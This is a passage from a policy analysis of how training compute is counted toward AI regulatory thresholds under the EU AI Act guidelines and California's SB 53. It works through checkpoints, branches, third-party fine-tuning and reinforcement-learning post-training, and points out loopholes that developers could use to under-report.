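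The two positions are compatible if an operation counts only when the chip performs it. Under that rule, an operation on a zero counts unless the chip skipped it. The rule also works for the hardware-based method, although the developer must make sure that H is not a peak speed that already assumes skipping.

#### Recomputed activations

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches them. Engineers call this gradient checkpointing, which is unrelated to the saved copies of a model that are also called checkpoints.

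Recalculating every activation once amounts to a second forward pass and raises the 6 in the formula to about 8. For the example model, this raises the total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum recommends excluding the extra operations because they save memory without making the model more capable. The Commission also lets providers exclude them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier count this exclusion among the loopholes in the Forum's guidance.

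Their objection is weaker for recomputation than for other kinds of uncounted work. Recomputation only repeats calculations the computer has already done, so a developer cannot improve a model by shifting effort into it. They still have a practical argument, because a developer that works from chip records has to estimate the recomputed share and subtract it, and too high an estimate would understate the total.

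### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68, even though they used only models whose developers had published the necessary details. One standard deviation above the average is a factor of about 2.1, although they also cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two.

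Some of the disagreement comes from missing information, as with Model B's utilisation, and some probably comes from what each method includes. Chip records capture everything the chips did, including recomputation and small operations that the formula ignores, as well as any other job that shared the chips.

How the developer measures utilisation matters too. Erben and colleagues define it by comparing the tokens processed per second with the most the chips could process, given the model's architecture. To calculate that, a developer has to know how many operations a token takes, and it will usually get this from the architecture. For a dense model:

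U = (6 × P × D ÷ L) ÷ (N × H)

Putting this U into N × L × H × U gives 6 × P × D again, so the two estimates must agree. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures, partly so that a large gap can expose under-reporting. That check works only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as the chips' activity records.

#### Combining the estimates

Erben and colleagues propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model has passed the threshold, because it favours neither method. If the hardware-based estimate for the example model were 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.4 times the other estimate, the geometric mean would be about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

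An annex to the same study uses the harmonic mean instead, which is always slightly lower when the estimates differ. The choice usually makes no difference. But with estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, below it, so a regulator that adopted the proposal would have to specify which mean to use.

Either mean also gives the wrong answer when only one estimate is bad. If a developer has exact token counts but only a rough guess at utilisation, averaging the two estimates is less accurate than using the one based on token counts. The study calls the geometric mean conservative, but a regulator that worries mainly about missing a model above the threshold would take the higher estimate or ask the developer to explain the gap.

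#### Which method to prefer

The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable, but considers chip-time good enough for a first estimate. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method to regulators. It works for any training technique, and cloud companies can use their own records to help check it.

The study's recommendation is hard to apply to a rule that excludes some kinds of work, because chip records do not distinguish training operations from those of an evaluation running alongside it. According to the study, only the architecture-based method can separate techniques. A developer that wants to use the Commission's exclusions will have to either calculate operations from the architecture or keep the excluded work on separate chips.

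The architecture-based method is also easier to use in advance, because the developer chooses P and D but can only forecast utilisation. The forecast may be wrong if the chips perform unevenly over several months.

### The Commission's 30% margin

The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It does not ask for a mean or a second estimate. The provider has to document its assumptions and the uncertainties. When it notifies the Commission, it gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With a 30% margin, the true value could be anything from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

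The permitted error matters mainly for models close to a threshold. The example model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP could be as low as 2.5 × 10^25 or as high as 4.7 × 10^25, and the developer's duties would be the same. But a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold, and still be within the permitted error. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

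The typical gap between the two methods, a factor of 1.4, also exceeds the 30% margin. A provider that calculates both ways will therefore often find that the higher figure lies outside the margin around the lower one. It would then be hard to report the lower figure in good faith without a reason to distrust the higher one. Providers can avoid this problem by calculating only one way, which gives them an incentive not to check.

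The guidelines are not entirely clear about what a provider with an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP should do. An estimate below the threshold normally calls only for monitoring, but a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A model estimated at 9.9 × 10^24 with a 30% margin has a nearly even chance of meeting it, so it would be odd to call that unlikely. The Commission could remove the doubt by asking for a notification whenever the top of the margin reaches the threshold, which for a 30% margin means estimates from about 7.7 × 10^24. Some providers would then notify it about models that turn out to be below 10^25, but they could avoid this by producing a better estimate.

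## Training that is paused, branched or continued from a checkpoint

Both measurement methods give the number of operations in one stretch of training. The example model has so far had only one stretch, its pre-training, but most released models have had several, sometimes months apart, and may share some of them with other models. A developer therefore needs a rule for which stretches count toward a model's total.

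### The path to the final parameters

Every checkpoint continues one earlier checkpoint, except in merged models, which combine several. With complete records, a developer can trace a model back, one stretch at a time, to the random numbers its parameters started from. The model's total is the sum of all the stretches on that path:

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The compute of the run is the sum c₁ + … + cₙ, where c₁ is the number of operations in the first stretch of training and cₙ is the number in the last, which ends with the finished model. The length of the breaks, the type of chips and the location do not affect the sum.

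The developer can save a running total of operations with each checkpoint. A new checkpoint's total is the total from the checkpoint it continued, plus the operations since then. A developer that doesn't keep this total may have to reconstruct it from old logs.

The European Commission's guidelines imply this rule without stating it in this form. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of one lifecycle. It also tells providers that build a model from existing parameters, for example by using them as a new model's starting values, to include the compute that produced those parameters. Without that provision, a developer could load an old model, call further training a new pre-training run and start counting from zero.

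President Biden's executive order had no provision for adding later training to the original run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could have used this gap. If training a more capable model from scratch would exceed the threshold, the developer could instead continue training an old model on general data, keeping the compute for the original and the additional training each below the threshold. They call this "disguised model retraining". SB 53 prevents it for a developer's own models by adding the compute used in later training to that of the original run.

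Suppose the developer of the example model goes back to its last pre-training checkpoint after four months and trains it on another 5 × 10^12 tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The running total is now 3.6 × 10^25 + 1.2 × 10^25 = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This leaves the total 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP below California's threshold, down from 6.4 × 10^25. The developer notified the Commission before pre-training, and the Commission still regards this as the same model, but the developer must update the model's documentation and continue to assess its risks.

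#### Work lost in a crash

When a crash stops a job, the developer reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps run since it was saved. The lost steps are not on the path, because no later checkpoint builds on them. The Commission's list of exclusions doesn't include crashes, but lost steps fall outside the Commission's general rule because they contribute nothing to the model's capabilities.

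On the 12,000 chips assumed earlier, pre-training the example model takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. A crash that destroys six hours of work wastes about 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of the pre-training total. Chip records include this lost compute, but an architecture-based estimate omits it if D counts only the tokens used to train the final parameters. A developer using chip records can subtract the lost hours or accept a slightly high figure.

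#### Models that grow between stretches

A developer can also add parameters to a trained checkpoint and continue training, which engineers call model expansion. The sum still works if the developer calculates the compute for each stretch using the model's size at the time. For example, if a model had 2 × 10^11 parameters for its first 5 × 10^12 tokens and 4 × 10^11 parameters for the next 10^13, its training took 6 × 10^24 + 2.4 × 10^25 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

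Pistillo and Villalobos consider such a total too low because expansion saves 20 to 76% of the compute, and they want regulators to allow for the saving. If those savings are relative to training an equally good model from scratch, the model in this example would count as between 3.8 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could not apply a 10^26 threshold to a range that wide. The same argument would justify an adjustment for every other improvement in training methods. Counting the operations actually performed is a less precise way to judge a model's ability, but two people with the same logs will get the same total.

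### Branches and abandoned work

A developer can train several branches from the same checkpoint. Suppose this developer starts one from the checkpoint at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it on 2.5 × 10^12 tokens of computer code.

| Stretch of training | Tokens | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Continuation | 5 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
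| Branch for code | 2.5 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 |

If the developer releases both the general model and the code model, their totals are 4.8 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. These add up to 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, but the sum counts the shared training twice. The developer has used only 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP altogether.

The answer is less clear if the developer also trains and releases a second branch, for medicine, with another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the shared training, each branch took 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the two together took 6.0 × 10^25. The Commission's broad definition of a model puts both branches in one lifecycle, which suggests counting 6.0 × 10^25. Its general rule is to count compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which suggests counting 5.4 × 10^25 for each branch, since neither branch improved the other. With twenty such branches,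 the first reading would give 1.68 × 10^26 and the second would still give 5.4 × 10^25 for each.

The smaller figure better indicates what any one model can do. The larger may be useful if a law applies to developers rather than individual models. Casper and colleagues raise that option because models that differ only by a little fine-tuning often behave alike, so assessing each separately could be redundant.

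#### Reasons to leave out an abandoned branch

Now suppose the code model turns out badly and the developer deletes it. The general model's total is 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the abandoned branch doesn't count and 5.4 × 10^25 if it does.

The Commission's exclusion for lessons learned by staff covers failed experiments in generating synthetic data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. An abandoned branch seems to qualify if the developer kept only what its staff learned from it. Erben and colleagues would also leave out such branches and count only the final training run. They reason that these branches are like earlier research, since every new model draws on what people learned from older ones and nobody adds the compute behind those lessons to its total.

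The exclusion applies only if the branch contributes nothing to the main model beyond what the developer learned from it. It no longer applies if the developer merges the branch into the main model or trains that model on text the branch generated.

#### Reasons to count it

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including work that does not lead directly to the final model. Developers often train, evaluate and retrain until they are satisfied, or train several versions with different settings and keep the best. Casper and colleagues consider the rejected versions an essential part of development.

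Their argument is strongest when the developer uses branches to select a winner. Suppose it trains ten branches of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each from the same checkpoint and releases the best. The path to the released model took 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer used 1.08 × 10^26 in total. The nine rejected branches contributed more than lessons for the staff, because the developer could not have picked the best of ten without training all ten. The Commission accepts this reasoning for private synthetic data, where providers must count the compute used to generate samples they later reject. The Commission does not explain why rejected branches should be treated differently.

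Counting all ten versions in full would still overstate what the model can do, because picking the best of ten probably helps much less than doubling the training of one. If the total is meant to predict ability, the compute along the path to the final model is the better measure, though it will be somewhat low for a model chosen this way. Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemised reports of their compute. Regulators could leave abandoned branches out of the total but require developers to list them in these reports, which would show whether selection had become a substantial part of the work.

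### Keeping track after a low first estimate

A provider that has to keep monitoring its compute after a low first estimate can track actual compute with running totals and work out expected compute from its training plans.

Expected compute matters because later stretches of training can be short. In the earlier example, a developer released a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then decided to train it with another 4 × 10^24. On 12,000 chips, the extra training takes about ten days and crosses the threshold after about five. The two-week deadline for notification also runs from the moment the provider knows that the model will meet the threshold, which here is probably when the developer commits chips to the extension. If the deadline ran only from the crossing, the Commission might not hear of the model until after training had ended.

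Erben and colleagues propose that developers send a first notice when they decide how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training starts. Developers would send a fuller notice when training ends and another when the model is final. Erben and colleagues concede that continuous or multi-stage training makes it harder to say which "training" these notices refer to. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by tying the first notice to the planned stretch of training that will take cumulative compute over the threshold.

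Even if the Commission has exempted a model above the threshold because it accepts that the model poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A large extension of training would probably change them that much.

California's definition fits gradual growth less well. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). For one large planned run, the starting date is obvious. If a developer extends a two-year-old model past 10^26 FLOP, it presumably initiates the training of a frontier model when the extension starts, since it may not have planned this two years earlier.

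### When another company continues the training

Adding up the compute along the path to a model works just as well when two companies trained it in turn. Deciding which company has duties is harder. Almost anyone can download an open model and train it a little further. At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

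The Commission exempts companies that make only minor changes to a model, according to its page on the guidelines. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

A third of the example model's training compute is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that continues the training with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds that threshold and becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself. Its duties on documentation, copyright and training data cover only its own modification.

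A company that adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP does not become a provider under this test, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the EU threshold. The Commission says it places duties on large modifiers because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risks. This suggests that it expects original providers to account for smaller modifications in their own risk assessments.

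The Commission uses a fraction because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same data. The example model reaches its limit of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP after about 6.7 × 10^12 additional tokens. A model with a tenth of the parameters and the same training data would have a limit one-tenth as large and reach it after the same number of tokens.

It may also be unclear who is modifying the model. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer supplies the data but the developer keeps the parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning becomes part of the lifecycle of the developer's own model.

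#### How much modifiers add in practice

The Commission expects that few modifications currently use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute for three families of models, Bloomz, Flan and Google's Minerva. DeepSeek came closer to a third when it made R1 from its own V3. If post-training was about 20% of R1's total compute, as Erben and colleagues estimate, it was about 25% of the compute used before it. Another company that had done the same work on V3 would still have been below a third.

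The rule leaves a gap for models just under the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the modified model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The second company is not a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's total does not include compute that the second used on its own account. Neither has to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a third more compute is then enough to cross the threshold.

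#### Several modifications in a row

Suppose the company working on the example model adds its 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two steps of 9 × 10^24, half a year apart. Each step is about 19% of the original model's compute. The Commission refers only to "the modification" and does not say whether successive modifications should be added together. On a literal reading, the company never becomes a provider. If it measures the second step against the already modified model, which took 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit rises to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

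There is a good case for adding the steps together. The company has trained the model on 7.5 × 10^12 more tokens, and the one-third test is meant to detect a significant change in the model, whether that takes one step or several. The Commission also adds up all the original provider's stretches of training, however far apart they are. A company making small monthly updates would have to keep a running total for years, but that seems a modest burden for anyone using compute on this scale. The Commission could settle the question with one sentence in its next revision.

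Pistillo and Villalobos include such a sentence in a proposal for the American threshold. They would add fine-tuning compute to the original compute if it exceeds 15% of the original, "in one instance or in the aggregate". For the example model, 15% is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so even one of the two steps would count.

The 15% figure comes from scaling laws. In the data used, a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, and measured losses vary by about 1%. The rule treats a model as more capable only if its loss improves by at least 2%. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which is rounded up to 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so the rule would exempt nearly everyone who adapts an existing model.

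A minimum of this kind works less well near a threshold. If a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and someone trains it further with 1.3 × 10^25, the rule would ignore the addition because it is just under 15%, even though it brings the total on the path to 1.03 × 10^26. It would be safer to apply the 15% minimum only when the full total is below the threshold, but then the minimum would no longer affect who has to report. It would only excuse small modifiers from calculating a total.

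#### If the original total is unknown

A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used, since this can't be determined from the model's parameters. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the total, the Commission uses the relevant threshold instead. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

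These limits can be much stricter than the ordinary ones. Without the original figure, a company adding 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the example model would become a provider after a single step. For an original model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit would fall from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, about ninety times lower. If a developer keeps its total secret, its customers are therefore more likely to have duties of their own. This gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the figure or estimate it.

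### Two Californian approaches to modified models

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set fixed compute thresholds. It would have applied to "covered models" that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

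Under a June 2024 draft, a company that did this much fine-tuning became the developer of the resulting model (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Below that amount, the result was only a "derivative" of the original model, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable safeguards against the derivative causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The Commission's guidelines now divide responsibility in much the same way.

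A fixed threshold is simpler because a company modifying a model needs to know only how much compute it used and whether the original model was covered. It also becomes stricter as models grow. SB 1047's threshold is 30% of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP model but only 3% for a 10^27 FLOP model. The Commission's threshold, a third of the original compute, instead allows larger modifications as models grow, so a company could add up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP to a 10^27 FLOP model without becoming a provider. A regulator could avoid both problems for very large models by setting the threshold at a third of the original compute or a fixed cap, whichever is lower.

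Pistillo and Villalobos point out a larger flaw in the SB 1047 test, which applied only if the original model was already covered. The example model, at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was not covered. Another company could have added 6 × 10^25 FLOP to it, for a total of 1.08 × 10^26, and the bill would apparently not have counted the two amounts together.

#### SB 53 and changes by third parties

SB 53 adds the compute a developer uses to modify a "preceding foundation model" to the compute of the original run. The model in this example is over the threshold if the company has to include a run that someone else performed, but below it, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, if the company counts only its own work.

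SB 53 doesn't make clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was still before the legislature, concluded that companies have no duties if they only fine-tune someone else's model. It relied on the definition of a developer, which refers to the compute that a person "has used, or intends to use". A reader quoted the clause on preceding models in reply and asked why the original run would not count. The reader's interpretation fits that clause better, but the definition of a developer makes the newsletter's interpretation reasonable too, so a court or an amendment may have to settle the question.

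Casper and colleagues give two policy reasons for leaving out the original run when the model is openly available. The modifier often cannot find out how much compute that run used, and everyone already has access to the model's capabilities. They would make an exception for a developer that had itself released the model within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise the developer could publish a half-trained model and then continue training it with the compute count reset to zero.

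This approach measures what a developer has contributed, which is a fair basis for deciding who should report but a poor guide to what the model can do. A model with 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP on its training path has the abilities that come from all that training, while the public has access only to the weaker original. Casper and colleagues allow that regulators may want special rules for open models that have already passed a threshold. The example model shows that regulators may also need such rules for open models that have not passed one.

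SB 53 could also make the original developer responsible for reporting changes that others make to its model. Large frontier developers must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Out of Control post objected that the bill did not say who had to have made the modification. An original developer may not know that someone has changed its model, especially if anyone can download the parameters. The post proposed adding a sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer. That would be sensible, but if the modifier has no duties either, nobody would have to report on the modified model.

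### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

The JRC collection that includes the study by Erben and colleagues also contains a framework for deciding whether a modified model counts as new based on how much its behaviour has changed. The one-third test uses compute as an indirect measure of that change.

A little training can change a model a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved results on various tasks with only 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. OpenAI probably used less than 10% more compute to turn GPT-4o into o1. An outside company that did the same to a model would be far below a third of the original compute and have no duties as a provider. A behavioural test could also deal with successive modifications, provided the regulator compared the latest version with the original rather than the previous version.

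However, behaviour is harder to measure than compute. Someone has to choose the tasks and decide how large a difference matters. A company might change a model's tone or language throughout without making it any more dangerous, while a small gain in one area, such as knowledge of pathogens, could matter a great deal. Results also come only after training, so a company could not know in advance whether it would become a provider.

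For that reason, compute remains the more practical test for planning, and tests of behaviour would be most useful for finding smaller modifications with large effects. The Commission could use behavioural tests this way without changing the AI Act. Under its guidelines, the deciding factor is already whether the model changes significantly, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that.

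## Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Adding up the stretches of training that led to a model doesn't settle which operations within each stretch count. This hardly matters in pre-training, where nearly all the operations belong to forward and backward passes that change the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the text it will learn from, which takes many forward passes that don't change the parameters. The example model exceeds California's threshold only if those passes count.

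### One step of reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning run repeats a short cycle, often thousands of times:

1. Generation: the developer gives the current model a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems, and the model writes several rollouts for each. Every token takes a forward pass, or about 2 × P operations.
2. Scoring: a program, a person or a reward model rates each rollout. Comparing a number with the known answer costs almost nothing, whereas a reward model has to read the whole rollout.
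3. Update: the computer runs the rollouts through the model again, forward and backward, and adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes about 6 × P operations per token, as in pre-training.

The update needs its own forward pass because generation does not keep the activations that the backward pass uses. Excluding scoring, each rollout token therefore takes 8 × P operations, the figure that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses to compare training schedules. The number of rollout tokens is the number of prompts times the rollouts per prompt times the average rollout length.

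Some methods use more compute. To stop the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, the developer may keep a frozen copy of that version, the reference model, and run it on every rollout too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts this extra forward pass, which raises the total to 10 × P per token. Training on the same rollouts a second time adds another 6 × P.

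If developers count only the tokens a model writes as rollout tokens, their count will be too low when the model is learning to use tools. The model also reads search results and program output, and processing those tokens takes compute during both generation and the update.

### The example model and the Californian threshold

The developer of the example model now takes the checkpoint at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it by reinforcement learning on 2 × 10^13 rollout tokens. That is as many tokens as it used in pre-training and the later continuation together, so learning from them costs the same again:

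Generation: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Update: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Without generation, the model's total is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold of 10^26. With generation, it is 1.12 × 10^26.

The Commission's annex on training compute does not mention rollouts, but they fit its description of private synthetic data, which providers have to include. They also clearly contribute to what the model can do. The provider should therefore report 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It is less clear whether generating rollouts qualifies under the Commission's narrower count for smaller models.

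SB 53 includes the compute for reinforcement learning. Every cycle of reinforcement learning involves generating rollouts, so the natural interpretation is that the total includes the compute for generation. A developer at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP could still argue that generation only produces data, and that the definition does not mention producing data. The argument is weak, because reinforcement learning requires rollouts, but it would let the developer avoid its duties under the law until a court or the legislature rejected it.

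Erben and colleagues include the compute used to generate rollouts because the rollouts depend on the model's current state, as the search did in AlphaGo Zero. That search used about 500 times as much compute as learning from the result (5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, compared with 10^11), whereas in the example model, generation uses a third as much compute as learning.

That ratio can rise quickly if the developer discards most of what the model writes. If it generates ten rollouts for every one it learns from, generation takes 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the FLOP used for the update, and the model's total is 2.56 × 10^26. A rule that counted only updates would still give 9.6 × 10^25. The Commission's rule on discarded samples covers this case, and its example is a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10.

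#### Rollouts stored for later

Erben and colleagues' second question, whether the computation depends on the model's current state, leaves a loophole for rollouts. Some of the answers used in Tülu 405B's preference tuning came from an earlier version of the model itself, yet the study treats them as reusable data and excludes the compute that generated them. A developer could generate all 2 × 10^13 rollout tokens from one frozen checkpoint, store them, and start the updates a week later. The rollouts would then look much like Tülu's stored answers, and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would drop out of the total.

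The model would probably learn less from old rollouts, since most of them would come from earlier, less capable versions of it. But a developer could refresh the stored rollouts every few days and lose little. The Commission's rule holds up better here because it does not depend on when the developer generated the text, as long as the text is private.

### Scoring and reward models

In step 2, a reward model with as many parameters as the example model would take 2 × P operations to process each token, adding 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. One with a tenth of the parameters would add 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

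In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) measured how much compute scoring can use. They trained language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, giving each run roughly the same compute but dividing it differently between generation, scoring and updates. When simple rules did the scoring, the best results often came from runs that used about 72% of the compute on updates and nearly all the rest on generation. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored each stage of a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning, the best runs used only about 44% on updates.

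If the second split held for the example model, its reinforcement learning would take about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, bringing the model's total to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This extrapolation is loose because the reward model was more than twice the size of the model it scored, and the experiment changed only a small set of added parameters. The experiment still shows that scoring can take more compute than generation.

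The Commission's exclusions cover training a reward model but not running one. A reward model's scores determine what the model being trained learns, so running it falls under the general rule and counts. Erben and colleagues agree that when a frozen reward model scores another model's output, only the scoring should count. They don't count scoring in the Tülu case, but there the scores applied to a fixed set of answers that other developers could use.

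| Computation | FLOP for the example model | Commission, cumulative total | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 1.6 × 10^25 | Counts | Probably counts | Counts |
| Running a reward model of equal size | 1.6 × 10^25 | Counts under the general rule | Unclear | Counts |
| Running a reference model | 1.6 × 10^25 | Counts under the general rule | Unclear | Counts |
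| Updating the parameters | 4.8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training the reward model | Varies | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded if frozen |

#### Why the Commission leaves out the training of reward models

The Commission gives no reason for this exclusion. One likely reason is that the reward model's parameters do not end up in the released model. A developer can also use one reward model to train many models, so its compute does not belong to any one of them. In addition, no one can measure how much of a reward model's compute carries over to the new model, which is Erben and colleagues' objection to broad counts.

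These reasons are convincing when the reward model is a modest extension of a model already counted in the total. If the developer copies the example model's checkpoint and trains the copy on 10^11 tokens of rated answers, the training takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half a percent of the compute used to produce the checkpoint, so leaving it out does no harm.

They are less convincing for value functions, which the Commission excludes in the same sentence. A value function is a model that estimates, partway through a rollout, how well the rollout is likely to turn out. Developers that use one usually train it alongside the main model on the same rollouts. If it has as many parameters as the example model and learns from every token, training it takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the main model's updates. It is also of little use for any other model, because it has learned to predict how the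 main model performs.

Erben and colleagues have a better rule for such pairs. They count the training of both models in a generative adversarial network, where one learns to produce convincing images while the other learns to spot fakes, because neither could have improved without the other. A value function trained alongside the main model is in much the same position. The Commission could limit its exclusion to auxiliary models whose training ended before the reinforcement learning began.

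Even that would leave out large reward models that a developer builds beforehand. According to the post by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". A developer close to a threshold could lower its reported total by shifting compute from the main model to a verifier. Dividing the verifier's compute fairly among all the models it trains would be hard, but the developer could easily report it on a separate line of the notification.

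### Fine-tuning and preference tuning

Other forms of post-training have so far used so little compute that it hardly matters how regulators count them. The compute for supervised fine-tuning is 6 × P × D, as it is for pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, assuming 9,000 training steps of 16,000 examples each and 1,000 tokens per example. Meta did not publish the number of examples per step, and Erben and colleagues call their figure an educated guess. If the real number were five times higher, fine-tuning would still have used only about 5% as much compute as pre-training.

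In the preference tuning of Tülu 405B, the reference model first works out how likely it would have been to write each of two answers. The model in training does the same, and the update then makes the better answer more likely relative to the reference. That takes 2 × P operations per token for the reference model and 6 × P for training. The total is again 8 × P, although here the 2 pays for reading answers that already exist:

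8 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is far less than the 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole model because the developers used only 150 million tokens for preference tuning, whereas the example model trains on 20 trillion rollout tokens.

### The growing share of post-training

Reinforcement learning has made post-training large enough to affect which models pass a threshold. The best public figures are for DeepSeek's models from early 2025. Post-training used roughly 20% of R1's compute. For R1-Zero, a related experimental model, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or about 17% of the total. R1-Zero's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

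Evidence from 2026 is more scattered. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the compute for one research group's whole development pipeline. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total excluding the compute used to generate data in advance. Generation used more chip time and energy than any other part of reinforcement learning.

That is surprising, because generation accounts for only a quarter of the 8 × P operations. This happens because a model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pre-training.

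A share of GPU-hours therefore overstates the share of operations. At the midpoints of both ranges, 17% of the GPU-hours is about 9% of the FLOP, and the extremes give 3% to 21%. Casual reports of compute shares rarely give the unit.

The same uncertainty affects developers that use the hardware-based method. At 12.5% utilisation, the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP of generation and updates for the example model would take 50,000 H100s about 118 days. A developer that knew only the chip-time and assumed a utilisation between 5 and 20% would estimate between 2.6 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. This range is far outside the Commission's 30% margin, so for reinforcement learning a developer should work from its token counts or measure utilisation directly.

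The highest reported share comes from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, says Cursor stated that reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 used more compute than pre-training the base model. The post also claims that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at the leading laboratories generally, but one company's statement about one model cannot establish that.

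There is less doubt that laboratories are moving toward more reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pre-training toward large amounts of reinforcement learning on an existing model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write an industry newsletter on chips and AI, say the laboratories are concentrating on scaling compute for reinforcement learning.

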